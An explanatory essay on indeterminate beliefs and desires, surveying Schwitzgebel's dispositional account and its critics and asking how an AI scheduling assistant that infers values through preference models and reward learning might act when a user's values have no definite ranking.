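# Indeterminate beliefs and desires, and how an AI system should act on them

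## What does it mean to say that a person's attitude is indeterminate?

In the philosophy of mind, an attitude is a mental state directed at some content, such as believing that it will rain, wanting a holiday or valuing a friendship. An attitude is indeterminate when the facts about a person do not settle whether she has it. This is a stronger claim than saying that nobody knows. If a man hides his opinion from everyone, nobody else knows what he thinks, but the facts still settle it. When an attitude is indeterminate, even a complete account of the person would not settle whether she has it.

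Philosophers have discussed indeterminate attitudes mostly in the case of belief. Such attitudes now matter in practice too, because people are building AI systems that take their goals from what their users want and value, and the usual methods assume that those attitudes are definite.

### Attitudes, ascriptions and dispositions

Belief is the standard example of an attitude. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. What someone believes is a proposition, which philosophers abbreviate as P, and different people can have different attitudes to the same proposition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else might fear it or doubt it. Eric Schwitzgebel, who has written the most on indeterminate cases, uses "attitude"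 more broadly. His *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) also counts loving baseball, resenting a colleague and valuing kindness over intelligence. The broader use suits questions about AI, since a designer usually cares more about what people want and value than about what they believe.

An ascription is a statement that someone has a given attitude. The attitude is something about her, while the ascription is something that another person says, that she says of herself, or that a computer program stores in a file, generally for some purpose.

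A disposition is a tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt in a dry jar is still disposed to dissolve in water, and most attitudes likewise persist when nothing is bringing them out. Each attitude involves many dispositions, including dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. In Schwitzgebel's description, someone who values her marriage will say that she does, but she will also put time into working through tensions without resenting it, accept some cost to her career, and feel alarmed if her spouse seems to be growing distant. He thinks that having the attitude consists in fitting a pattern like that well enough. Many other philosophers think that it consists in having the right sort of representation stored in the mind, and that the pattern is a sign of that representation.

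Not believing P is different from believing that P is false. A traveller who has no idea whether a restaurant is open believes neither that it is open nor that it is shut. Philosophers use the word "disbelief" only for the stronger state, believing that not-P. Rosa's paper *How should we ascribe the third stance?* compares belief and disbelief with being on the fence, a state in which a person relies on neither P nor not-P in her reasoning and would naturally express herself by asking whether P is true.

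The undecided traveller plainly lacks the belief. But in what Schwitzgebel calls an in-between case, it is not quite right to say either that the person believes P or that she doesn't. The same goes for wanting and valuing.

### Dana

Suppose Dana sincerely says that her family matters more to her than her work, and argues for this view against colleagues who disagree. Yet she plans most of her weekends around work, and a success there moves her more than a good day at home does. An assistant program runs her calendar, and she has told it to resolve scheduling clashes by itself. Two invitations arrive for the same Saturday, one to her daughter's swimming gala and one to an optional workshop with a client, and the program has to choose between them based on what she values.

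People like Dana are not rare. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Some Pragmatic Considerations Against Intellectualism about Belief*, mentions almost exactly her case, a person who sincerely endorses "family is more important than work" but consistently gives their time to work. We might describe such a person in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse.

The most natural explanation is that Dana does value one of the two more, and we haven't yet found out which. Suppose her firm is short of staff until March, or the family badly needs the money. Then the working weekends hardly count against what she says. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2000) gives a similar example. Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge but doesn't offer any to a thirsty guest, because he is stingy with his beer. His stinginess explains his silence without casting doubt on the belief.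 We can check whether the odd behaviour occurs only in the special circumstances. If the firm hires more people and Dana goes back to spending weekends with her children, the staff shortage was the explanation. Alternatively, a diary might show that she talks about family mainly to persuade herself, which would suggest that she values work more. In either case, the more evidence we have, the more clearly it favours one answer.

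Dana shows little sign of being unsure. If she were, she would say that it's probably family but that she keeps changing her mind, she would ask friends what they think, and she would be about as hesitant at her desk on Monday as with her children on Sunday. But she doesn't waver when she argues or when she fills in the weekend. Philosophers measure degrees of confidence by credence, a number from 0 (certain that P is false) to 1 (certain that P is true). They often tie this number to betting, so that someone with a credence of .75 should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if P is true and nothing otherwise. Schwitzgebel argues that a credence of .6 describes the mild doubt one has about an election, whereas the subjects in his own cases are quite confident of one thing in some situations and quite confident of the opposite in others.

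Being unsure is a definite state. Friedman's *Suspended Judgment* describes the agnostic as undecided between P and not-P but as having a settled attitude. If Dana were undecided, "Dana is undecided" would simply be true.

Conflict comes in a mild and a strong form. In the mild form, Dana loves both her family and her work without reservation, but a family event and a client's workshop fall on the same Saturday. She would feel torn and would mind missing either, but the trouble would vanish if the client moved the workshop to Monday. The mild form leaves open which of the two matters more to her. In the strong form, she has two definite rankings, one with family on top and one with work on top. Some philosophers accept contradictory attitudes of this kind. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), doubts that anyone can fully have both, because the tendencies that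 make up one get in the way of the tendencies that make up the other. The best evidence for the strong form would be two complete patterns in one person, each with its own words, plans and feelings. Dana has something closer to a single pattern, in which her words favor one side and most of her plans and feelings favor the other.

The remaining description is that there is no fact about whether she values family or work more. Suppose that the firm has plenty of staff, her diary contains no secrets, she isn't hesitating, and she has lived like this for ten years. An observer who knew everything about her could say in detail when she favours family and when she favours work. If asked whether she values family more, he could only repeat that detail, some of which supports "yes" and some "no". This is a bit like asking whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, which measuring him to the nearest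 micron won't settle.

The evidence for this last description is partly negative, which is a weakness. The special circumstances turn out not to explain the behaviour, the signs of doubt are missing, and each new fact adds detail without tipping the balance. A stubborn opponent can always answer that one more fact is waiting to be found. How good that answer is depends on what attitudes are. If having an attitude is just a matter of one's dispositions, then once all of Dana's dispositions are known there is nothing left to look for. If it is a matter of something stored in her head, there might be. (Dennett and Davidson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, arrive at indeterminacy by a different road. They tie a person's beliefs to the best interpretation of her behaviour, and two incompatible interpretations may be equally good.)

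Only the last description is a case of indeterminacy, in which the question "which does Dana value more?" has no correct answer, however much anyone knows. Ignorance is a fact about the observer. Being unsure and being in conflict are facts about Dana, and each can be reported correctly by saying that she hasn't decided or that she is strongly attached to both. The difference matters for the calendar program because the obvious remedies differ. Ignorance calls for more data, doubt may call for helping Dana to think, and a conflict between two things she loves may only need better scheduling. If her attitude is indeterminate, none of these remedies will reveal which she values more, because there is no ranking to find.

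### How an AI system gets its values from people

Value specification means deciding what an AI system should aim at. A designer could in principle write the aim down directly, but an aim as broad as "act on what Dana values" is usually inferred from what people say, choose or rate. Dana's program could use any of these three kinds of evidence.

- It could learn from statements. On the day she installs it, the program asks for her priorities, and she types that family comes first. It books the gala.
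- It could learn from choices. The program goes through last year's calendar and looks for the goals that would make those bookings sensible. Researchers call the general technique inverse reinforcement learning. It books the workshop.
- It could learn from ratings. The program shows her pairs of draft weekends, asks which she prefers, and from several hundred answers trains a reward model, a learned function that scores new plans by how much she would supposedly like them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, begins in much this way. Which event it books depends on how she answered.

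These look like quite different procedures, but a good deal of the research puts the same mathematics underneath all of them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, a model called Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability that a person makes choice *c* as

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)]).

U is her utility function, which gives each outcome a higher number the more she prefers it, and E[U(*c*)] is the average utility she can expect from choice *c*. β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

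Suppose Dana had to choose between work and family on twenty weekends last year and chose work on fifteen. She chose work three times as often as family, so exp(β · (U(work) − U(family))) equals 3, and the difference in utility is about 1.1/β in favour of work. The program treats the five family weekends as noise, meaning occasions when she failed to choose what she preferred. Because the formula assumes a single U, the program can only estimate what U is, and no record of her weekends could show that U doesn't exist. Even an equal split would give a difference of zero, which means that she is indifferent, and indifference is also a definite attitude that Dana doesn't have.

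Researchers have extended the model from choices to direct comparisons between options and to things people say, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. So Dana's typed sentence, her old calendar and her ratings can all be evidence about the same function. When they disagree, the model has to treat some of the evidence as noisier than the rest.

This isn't true of every method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the standard approach for assuming that preferences are static and complete, where "complete" means that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent, and they list alternatives that leave some options unranked. But the assumption is widespread and often unstated. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences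 as a stand-in. This count describes researchers' usual practice, and we can't tell from it how many of them would defend the assumption if challenged.

A designer who wants to treat a person's attitude as definite can decide in advance which kind of evidence to trust, but Dana's case shows why that is awkward. Schwitzgebel's blog post *two roles for belief attribution* (2017) points out that attributing a belief can convey what a person sincerely vouches for, and can also help others predict and explain what she will do. For most people on most subjects, one attribution serves both purposes. But Kennedy, a character in the post, sincerely says that money beyond a basic income doesn't matter much, while Kennedy's choices and emotional reactions suggest otherwise. Dana's statements and calendar conflict in the same way. A designer whose program learns from her statements has in effect chosen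 the first purpose, and one whose program learns from her calendar has chosen the second, but neither choice shows that the other kind of evidence is mistaken.

The client wants an answer about the workshop by noon on Friday. If the program does nothing, the place goes to someone else, so leaving the slot blank is also a decision. The program therefore needs a way to act on an attitude that may have no definite content. It also has to decide whether to make the attitude definite. It could write "family first" in Dana's profile and treat the matter as closed. It could book so consistently in one direction that her calendar amounts to a ranking, whatever the profile says. Or it could prompt and remind Dana until she adopted the ranking it had assumed. She asked it to run a calendar, and it could handle this Saturday's booking without doing any of these things.

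## Are there people who neither believe nor fail to believe something?

Whether there could be anything left to find out about Dana depends on what it is to have an attitude. Cases like hers are most clearly indeterminate on the account Schwitzgebel has defended since the early 2000s, which he develops mainly for belief.

### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel uses "stereotype" to mean the cluster of properties that we associate with a thing. In an example adapted from Hilary Putnam, the stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs. A white or three-legged tiger is still a tiger, though not a stereotypical one. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of dispositions. The one for being hot-tempered includes getting angry at small provocations, cooling off slowly after a fight and quickly feeling frustrated when something gets in one's way. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of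 Belief*, Schwitzgebel argues that being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting this stereotype, and that belief works in much the same way.

His stock example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge, and the dispositions that go with it are of three kinds.

- Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to say and do things. The believer says that there is beer in the fridge if someone asks, and goes there when she wants one.
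- Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences. She would feel surprise if she opened the fridge and found no beer.
- Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter further mental states, for instance to conclude that there is beer in the house.

Some dispositions mix behavior and feeling, such as the tendency to search the shelves anxiously when the beer seems to have run out. Nobody could finish the list of dispositions, and two people would draw up slightly different lists. But they would agree on most of the central items, just as they would agree on what a typical chair is like.

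On this account, to believe P is to match the dispositional stereotype for believing P "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of inner assent isn't sufficient, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't really understand. The more of the dispositions someone has, and the more central they are, the more apt it is to say that she believes P.

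That definition depends heavily on the word "appropriate", whose meaning Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves to context. Suppose a child has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, and remembers it, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to predict how she will do on a quiz about dates, we can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620. If we want to know what she understands about the settlement of America, we would hesitate to say so. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the best way to describe it changes.

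Schwitzgebel's account of belief differs from behaviourism because it counts experiences as well as actions. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures that have opinions about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. Schwitzgebel can say that these creatures have beliefs, since they still have the thoughts and feelings that go with those opinions.

The internal workings behind someone's dispositions don't count toward whether they believe something. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose internal workings are as different from ours as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, wouldn't buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He expects most of us to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If he is right, no fact about brains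 or stored sentences could settle whether someone with mixed dispositions has a belief.

### Excuses, and why they run out

Joe's stinginess with his beer is what Schwitzgebel calls an excusing condition. The dispositions in a stereotype hold only if other things are equal, just as Los Angeles traffic slows around five on weekdays unless it is a holiday or a freak snowstorm has blocked the roads. If speaking would set off a bomb, or if Joe has momentarily blacked out, his silence doesn't count against the belief at all.

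Now suppose Joe tells his guest there is no beer, and he isn't lying, has understood the question and is under no outside pressure. Nothing excuses his answer, and we would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. The case is harder to classify if Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but thinks Budweiser isn't a kind of beer. His mistake partly excuses his answer, and it is unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge.

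Schwitzgebel doubts that explicit rules could tell the deviations we excuse from genuine gaps better than practised judgement does. In practice, we judge how widely the pattern is likely to break down and how much that would matter to us. One possible rule is that we excuse a deviation when it stays within a narrow range of circumstances. Joe's deviation fits this rule, because once his guest has gone home he will again act and think like a man with beer in his fridge. Schwitzgebel finds the rule true but unhelpful, since saying that a deviation doesn't threaten the general pattern is only another way of saying that we are willing to overlook it.

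Excuses must have limits, though, or we could save any ascription by excusing each thing that didn't fit. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel suggests roughly that we should refuse an excuse when accepting it would make the generalisation useless. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the street still believes that it will hold him, because his deviation is narrow and arguably excused. Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism, sincerely judges that death is not bad. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not only at the thought of pain. He regrets the deaths of good people partly for their own sake, and he tries to put off his own death. If we invented an excuse for each of these, we would learn little from "Kaipeng believes that death is not bad" beyond what he will say in a discussion.

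### From missing dispositions to a vague predicate

Schwitzgebel's argument for in-between cases then takes five steps.

1. Believing P involves many dispositions, or one very broad disposition with many sides to it.
2. A person can have some of this pattern and lack other parts of it without an excuse. Otherwise there would have to be a law of nature by which anyone with enough of the pattern to be a candidate for the belief also had all the rest of it, apart from excused gaps.
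3. So there is a range of possible people between those who have the whole pattern and those who have none of it. The range has many dimensions, since different people lack different parts.
4. No bright line divides this range into believers and non-believers.
5. So "believes that P" is a vague predicate, as "tall" is, and it has borderline cases.

The second step is hard to deny, since the law it rules out would be a very strange one. Schwitzgebel presents the fourth only as plausible, and it depends on how vague words work, which is a dispute of its own. (He finds it convenient to give up the principle that every statement is either true or false, but tries to phrase most of his points so that they don't depend on this.)

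Careful speakers qualify other predicates of this kind instead of giving a plain yes or no. Schwitzgebel's computer is almost always stable but tends to be unstable after a print job. His invented acquaintance Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, and Tim is stubborn on weekdays and compliant at weekends. If asked whether Tim is stubborn, it is sensible to say when he is and when he isn't. By analogy, if someone has only part of the pattern for believing P, we should say which part.

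Schwitzgebel thinks that people who reject his theory of belief should accept the argument too. Functionalists identify a belief by its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes, and a state can fill part of a role. For interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett, ascribing a belief can make partial sense of someone's behaviour. Representationalists think that believing P requires a stored representation of P. Schwitzgebel replies that on any serious version of their theory, a representation counts as a belief only if it plays the right part in the person's thinking, and it may play only some of that part. He thinks their metaphor of the mind putting sentences into "belief boxes" is misleading, because a sentence is presumably either in a box or not.

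This reply works better against some representationalists than others, as Schwitzgebel's own later writing suggests. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel, 2023), a chapter for the 2026 collection *The Nature of Belief*, lists in-between cases and gradual changes of belief among the things that representationalists have trouble modelling. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2025), an excerpt from the chapter on his blog, attributes a thesis called Discreteness to a strong version of the theory in the spirit of Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. According to Discreteness, a representation is normally either present or absent, and any exceptions are brief or rare. Someone who accepts that could allow for a moment of transition while a belief forms, but not for a state like Dana's that lasts ten years. So representationalists can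 allow lasting in-between cases, but some of them have a principled reason not to.

The five steps establish only that there can be borderline cases of belief. Schwitzgebel turns to examples to address whether any particular person is one.

### Ellen, Geraldine, Juliet and Ben

Ellen studied Spanish for four years at school. She will sincerely agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, because *mesa*, *vaca* and most of the others she knows are. But she has also learned a few words like *anarquista*, which is masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she uses them correctly. She wouldn't agree to the rule if one of these words came to mind, but usually none does. She would therefore defend the rule in a debate, even though the way she talks about male anarchists doesn't fit believing it. This is a mild case, since a little reflection would probably lead her to believe that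 not all such nouns are feminine.

Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticises a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. She defends him just as sincerely when her husband raises the subject. Yet when Adam comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and she sees through his denials. In one mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes marijuana, and in another she would take it back and mean it. She says both things sincerely at different times, and her feelings are divided too, so we can't sort her dispositions into words on one side and behaviour on the other.

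Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and finds the case for racial equality compelling. She argues for it often and vehemently, and blatant racism shocks her. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A clever remark surprises her more when it comes from a black student. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to see black applicants as capable than she does for other applicants. She may know all this and try to correct it, which sometimes makes her condescending. She needn't be deceiving herself, so she may have no hidden opinion to uncover.

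Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be shut for a month, and realises at once that he must take another route. Yet on the next two mornings he finds himself driving towards the bridge. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning although his new route passes the shop. If asked, he would say that the bridge was shut, but his driving and planning mostly fit the belief that it is open.

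Ben is the least convincing of the four examples. It seems natural to say he knows the bridge is shut, and most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. Schwitzgebel agrees that Ben knows but denies that knowledge requires full belief, because he takes knowing to be a capacity and believing to be a tendency. In *Knowing That P Without Believing that P*, he and Blake Myers-Schulz give five cases in which they think someone knows something without believing it, and evidence that other people share their intuitions. Still, readers who are surer that knowledge requires belief than that Ben is in between will count this against Schwitzgebel's view. Schwitzgebel also concedes that Ben may fully believe the bridge is shut for a moment as he reads the email, with all his dispositions in line, before returning to the in-between state.

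Schwitzgebel argues that even a complete list of Geraldine's dispositions would not settle whether she believes that Adam smokes. "There are no further facts to report," he writes. That claim comes from his theory of belief, not from the examples, so someone who thinks that beliefs are stored in the head can reject it. The characters are also invented, so although most of us know people like them, the examples don't show how common such people are.

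### The rival verdicts

Other philosophers had discussed cases like these before 2010, and Schwitzgebel found that all of them had preferred some other verdict.

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet simply believes in racial equality. On this pro-judgment view, people believe what they sincerely judge to be true when they think about it. They argue that belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler uses "alief" for automatic and habitual responses that aren't sensitive to either, so Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. Zimmerman adds that in a case like Ben's, it would be out of place to call the person ignorant or try to persuade him with arguments, as we might with someone who thought the bridge was open.

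Schwitzgebel replies that they divide the mind in the wrong place. When he starts parking in a new lot, the direction he walks on leaving the office may change at once, without conscious thought. Considered judgements, however, can be hard to change. Juliet's egalitarianism is bound up with her politics, and he doubts that it rests mainly on an even-handed reading of the research. Our reactions to such people are also divided. We wouldn't lecture Ben on the state of the bridge, but we might remind him of the email and tell him it was stupid to assume the bridge was open. We can praise Juliet's grasp of the research, but we can hardly praise her for having deep egalitarian convictions.

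David Hunter holds the opposite view, the anti-judgment view, on which Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent but is alienated from her belief. Schwitzgebel would lean towards this view if he had to pick a side, because her students and colleagues have to deal mostly with her daily conduct. But hardly anyone says "I believe this, and it's false", and he thinks the oddness of that sentence points to something Hunter leaves out. A person who rejects P as false lacks one of the central dispositions of someone who believes P, so an alienated belief is already a case of in-between belief.

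According to the shifting view, which Darrell Rowbottom has defended, a person's confidence changes with the situation. Ben is confident that the bridge is shut while he reads the email and much less confident as he drives towards it. But the view doesn't tell us what Juliet's general attitude is while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. It should, because beliefs don't lapse when our attention is elsewhere. Juliet can also show conflicting attitudes at the same time. When she marks a black student's essay in defence of racial equality, she may undervalue the essay while agreeing with its conclusion. Rowbottom's later paper, *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the view against criticism and offers two mechanisms by which confidence might change.

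The remaining verdict is that Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that they aren't, which seems to be Brie Gertler's position. Schwitzgebel objects that this is confusing unless we also say in which respects she acts and thinks like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't. Once we have said that, he can't see what the two contradictory beliefs add. If we say instead that one part of her believes in equality and another part doesn't, and we mean this literally, we have to explain how the parts communicate and how many other beliefs they share.

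Schwitzgebel suspects that all these views owe something to the wish for a tidy answer. In *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, Tumulty also argues that some belief ascriptions have no determinate truth-value, and traces this wish to the assumption that whenever we fail at one cognitive activity, we succeed at another. Someone who assumed this would think that if Juliet has failed to believe in equality, she must have succeeded in believing something else, when she may only have got partway to believing in equality.

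### Describing instead of ascribing

When a plain yes and a plain no are both slightly wrong and we want to be careful, Schwitzgebel advises avoiding both and describing the person's dispositions. We could say that Geraldine defends Adam to his father and means it, that she is frightened when he comes home with bloodshot eyes, and that what she tells her therapist depends on her mood. It also helps to mention any familiar pattern the case resembles, here self-deception, and to say which dispositions matter for the purpose at hand. This is different from saying that she has no opinion, since she has many of a believer's dispositions on both sides.

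We often don't need a description this long. If we only want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, "yes, she believes the races are equally intelligent" is a good answer. If one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, "no, she doesn't" is a fair warning. Similarly, Schwitzgebel's computer is stable enough for his son to play games on during a flight, but Schwitzgebel wouldn't call it stable to a friend who wanted to print her dissertation. The two answers about Juliet don't conflict, since each is shorthand for the dispositions that matter in that conversation. But either could mislead in a different conversation. A student who had heard only the "yes" meant for the debate would go into Juliet's class badly misinformed.

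### The pragmatic argument

Schwitzgebel admits that his disagreement with Zimmerman and Gendler is partly about terminology. They could grant everything he says about Juliet's reactions and still reserve the word "belief" for her considered judgements. He replies that there are only better and worse ways of classifying things, given the facts and what we care about, and no correct metaphysics of belief for us to discover. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), he calls a case "antecedently open" when more than one classification would fit the facts well enough. We can then choose between the classifications, and it makes sense to ask what would follow from each choice.

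Schwitzgebel worries that the pro-judgment view, on which sincere judgment is enough for belief, invites a "noxiously comfortable view of ourselves", on which we count as free of prejudice once our arguments are in order. The 2017 paper describes Daniel, a graduate student who insists that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as lawyers and professors. He corners a man clearing tables in a diner to tell him that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy. Yet he steps aside in hallways for well-dressed people and cares more about their approval. On the pro-judgment view, Daniel has the right belief and only his habits are at fault.

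He also points out that some beliefs take much longer to form than others. When he hears that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, many of his dispositions change almost at once. He will take his questions to John and put forms in John's box. It takes longer to come to believe that one's marriage is worth preserving, or that one's students deserve respect. A person may say so sincerely and still need a long time to bring the rest of her reactions into line. If we reserve "believes" for people who have largely done this, we will be reminded of the work that remains after saying so.

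This rests on the view that we ascribe beliefs because we want to know what people will do, feel and conclude. Schwitzgebel supports this view with a thought experiment about two friends, Trina and Jordan, who have exactly the same dispositions regarding plaid dungarees but quite different internal workings. If we said that Trina "believes" the dungarees are hideous and that Jordan "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a third word for what the two have in common, and we would use that word for most purposes.

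The example closest to Dana's comes from Schwitzgebel's own life. He says that he values family over work, and on reflection, being a good father seems to him vastly more important than writing a few more essays. But he leaves for work early and comes home late. On family holidays his mind wanders to philosophy, and his growing reputation elates him more than his son's successes at school. When his wife asks whether he really believes that family is more important, he thinks the best answer is "kind of". The example starts with what he values and ends with what he believes. He had already suggested that desires have dispositional stereotypes too, but whether they can be indeterminate in the same way is a further question.

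This is an argument for using the word "belief" in a certain way, and it may not succeed even at that. A defender of the pro-judgment view could tell Schwitzgebel that he does believe family matters more and is failing to live up to it. That rebuke is at least as stern as saying he "kind of" believes it, and it draws just as much attention to the gap. The argument also has no force against someone who thinks that facts about stored representations settle what he believes, since she already thinks the question has a definite answer.

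## Could these cases be explained without indeterminacy?

Schwitzgebel's critics mostly agree that there are people like Juliet and Geraldine, but they think there are further facts beyond how such people act, think and feel. Some think that a person's confidence changes with her surroundings. Others think that her mind contains definite beliefs, perhaps contradictory ones, that explain her mixed behaviour.

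### Confidence that changes with the setting

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, began with three examples from Schwitzgebel (2001). In his first year at university, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of Konstantin, a student who lived across the hall. At eighty he will have forgotten Konstantin altogether, and for years in between he will remember the surname only on some occasions. Roshini, a schoolteacher, always lists the low prime numbers correctly, but she usually accepts a definition of "prime" that wrongly includes 1. In some settings Antonio feels sure that God exists, and in others he feels just as sure that God doesn't.

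Rowbottom offers a simpler description of each case. Schwitzgebel may be losing access to a memory. If failing to recall something in some circumstances made a belief in-between, all our beliefs would be in-between, because enough alcohol would stop us from remembering any of them. Roshini has two beliefs that don't fit together, as even brilliant people sometimes do. In Antonio's case, strength of feeling is a poor guide to strength of belief. Rowbottom quotes Frank Ramsey's remark that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted", which is why Ramsey proposed measuring belief by bets instead.

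The point about alcohol is weak, because drunkenness is a clear excusing condition. But Rowbottom seems right about Roshini. If a pupil pointed out that her definition included the number 1, she would correct it, and there would no longer be anything about her that was hard to describe.

He also argues that credences could describe any in-between states there are. Write c(P | B) for someone's credence in P given background information B. She can have c(P | B) = 0 and c(P | B′) = 1 at the same moment without any inconsistency. Suppose a man is certain that a café is open if its lights are on and shut if they are off, and before he turns the corner he thinks there is a 70% chance that they are on. His credence that the café is open is then

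c(open) = c(open | on) · c(on) + c(open | off) · c(off) = 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7.

He will be certain one way or the other when he gets there, but his credence is .7 now, and it would still be .7 if he fell asleep on the bus. So when the settings differ only in the information they supply, Schwitzgebel's objection to the shifting view does not apply. He objects that the view leaves out what Juliet thinks while she mows the lawn.

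Antonio's case is different because he learns nothing new about whether God exists by walking into a church, and he knew beforehand that he would feel sure once inside. Rowbottom allows for this by supposing that Antonio's betting changes with his mood alone. He suggests that in-between believing might simply be having a credence that is highly sensitive to context.

What is Antonio's credence while he is asleep? It could be the last one he had, but then his view about God would depend on whether he fell asleep in church or while reading philosophy. It could be an average. If he spends half his time at .95 and half at .05, the average is .5, which describes an agnostic, and Antonio is never agnostic. Or we could say only that he would be at .95 in church and at .05 in a seminar. That is the most accurate of the three, but it describes his dispositions and gives no single answer to whether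 he believes in God. Rowbottom might not mind, since he says he has no fundamental objection to in-between states. His proposal is useful because we can use credences to describe how Antonio would bet, but in cases like this one it redescribes the indeterminacy without removing it.

Rowbottom's last example shows that a partial match with a stereotype isn't always an in-between case. A skater tells himself that the ice is dangerously thin, keeps away from the worst of it and shudders at the thought of falling through. Yet he doesn't warn anyone and lets other people say that the ice is safe, because he is a prankster who hopes to watch someone fall in. Schwitzgebel can treat the prankster's malice as an excuse, just as he treats Joe's stinginess with his beer. The malice explains only what the prankster does in front of other people. When he is alone on the lake, he thinks and skates like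 someone who is certain that the ice is thin. A similar excuse wouldn't explain Juliet's case, because her reactions are mixed in private too.

### Two beliefs in separate stores

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a more ambitious alternative. They think beliefs are relations to mental representations, which the mind stores as literally as a computer stores data. They also think the mind has many separate stores, or fragments, whose contents can contradict each other. Their example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could believe all three because he didn't consider them together.

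On this theory, Juliet has an egalitarian belief in one fragment and a racist belief in another. She draws on the first when she speaks and plans, while the second guides her quick, unthinking reactions. Geraldine believes both that Adam smokes marijuana and that he doesn't, even when she is busy at work and not thinking about him. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can therefore explain how people who are asleep or distracted still have beliefs, because the beliefs stay stored when attention moves elsewhere.

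Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish storing a belief from having access to it, which comes in degrees. A representation may be available to many mental systems or only a few, easily or with effort, and under many conditions or hardly any. As Schwitzgebel's memory of Konstantin's surname fades, we could test whether he can produce it unaided, recognise it in a list or correct someone who gets it wrong. They think the case looks indeterminate only because the story leaves out how he would do on such tests.

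Their main argument is that stored representations explain experimental results that dispositions can't.

- People sort playing cards faster and with fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The two tasks put the same cards in the same pile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to the extra "nots" in the second representation.
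- In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith had people spend time turning knobs, a pointless and boring job, and then asked them to tell others waiting to take part that it was fun. They paid some people $20 for this and others $1. The people who got $1 later said they liked the job more. According to dissonance theory, $20 justified the lie but $1 didn't, so the low-paid group eased their discomfort by coming to believe that they hadn't lied.
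- In a 2012 experiment, Reverberi and colleagues showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". Flashing a 3 too briefly for them to notice made them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 didn't help with a 3. This suggests that the mind applies a rule of inference to the structure of what it stores.

Dissonance could also explain why Geraldine judges her friend harshly, which Schwitzgebel's description includes but doesn't explain. Hearing about her friend's daughter would activate both of Geraldine's beliefs about Adam, the contradiction would be painful, and she would relieve the pain by being hard on her friend.

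These results are good evidence that the mind relies heavily on representations with some structure, but much weaker evidence that Geraldine has two definite beliefs. The knob-turners replaced one opinion with another, and the result doesn't show that they kept both. None of these experiments followed a person whose words and reactions diverged for years. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply the theory to such people by analogy, and the strength of that analogy depends on the theory of separate stores.

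Schwitzgebel can accept that representations help to produce Juliet's behaviour, but he denies that each belief we ascribe to her corresponds to one of them. In his chapter for *The Nature of Belief*, he argues that representationalists reify "a cartoon sketch of the mind". He rejects Discreteness, which treats representations as all-or-nothing, and also challenges representationalists over tacit beliefs, which people seem to have without ever putting them into words.

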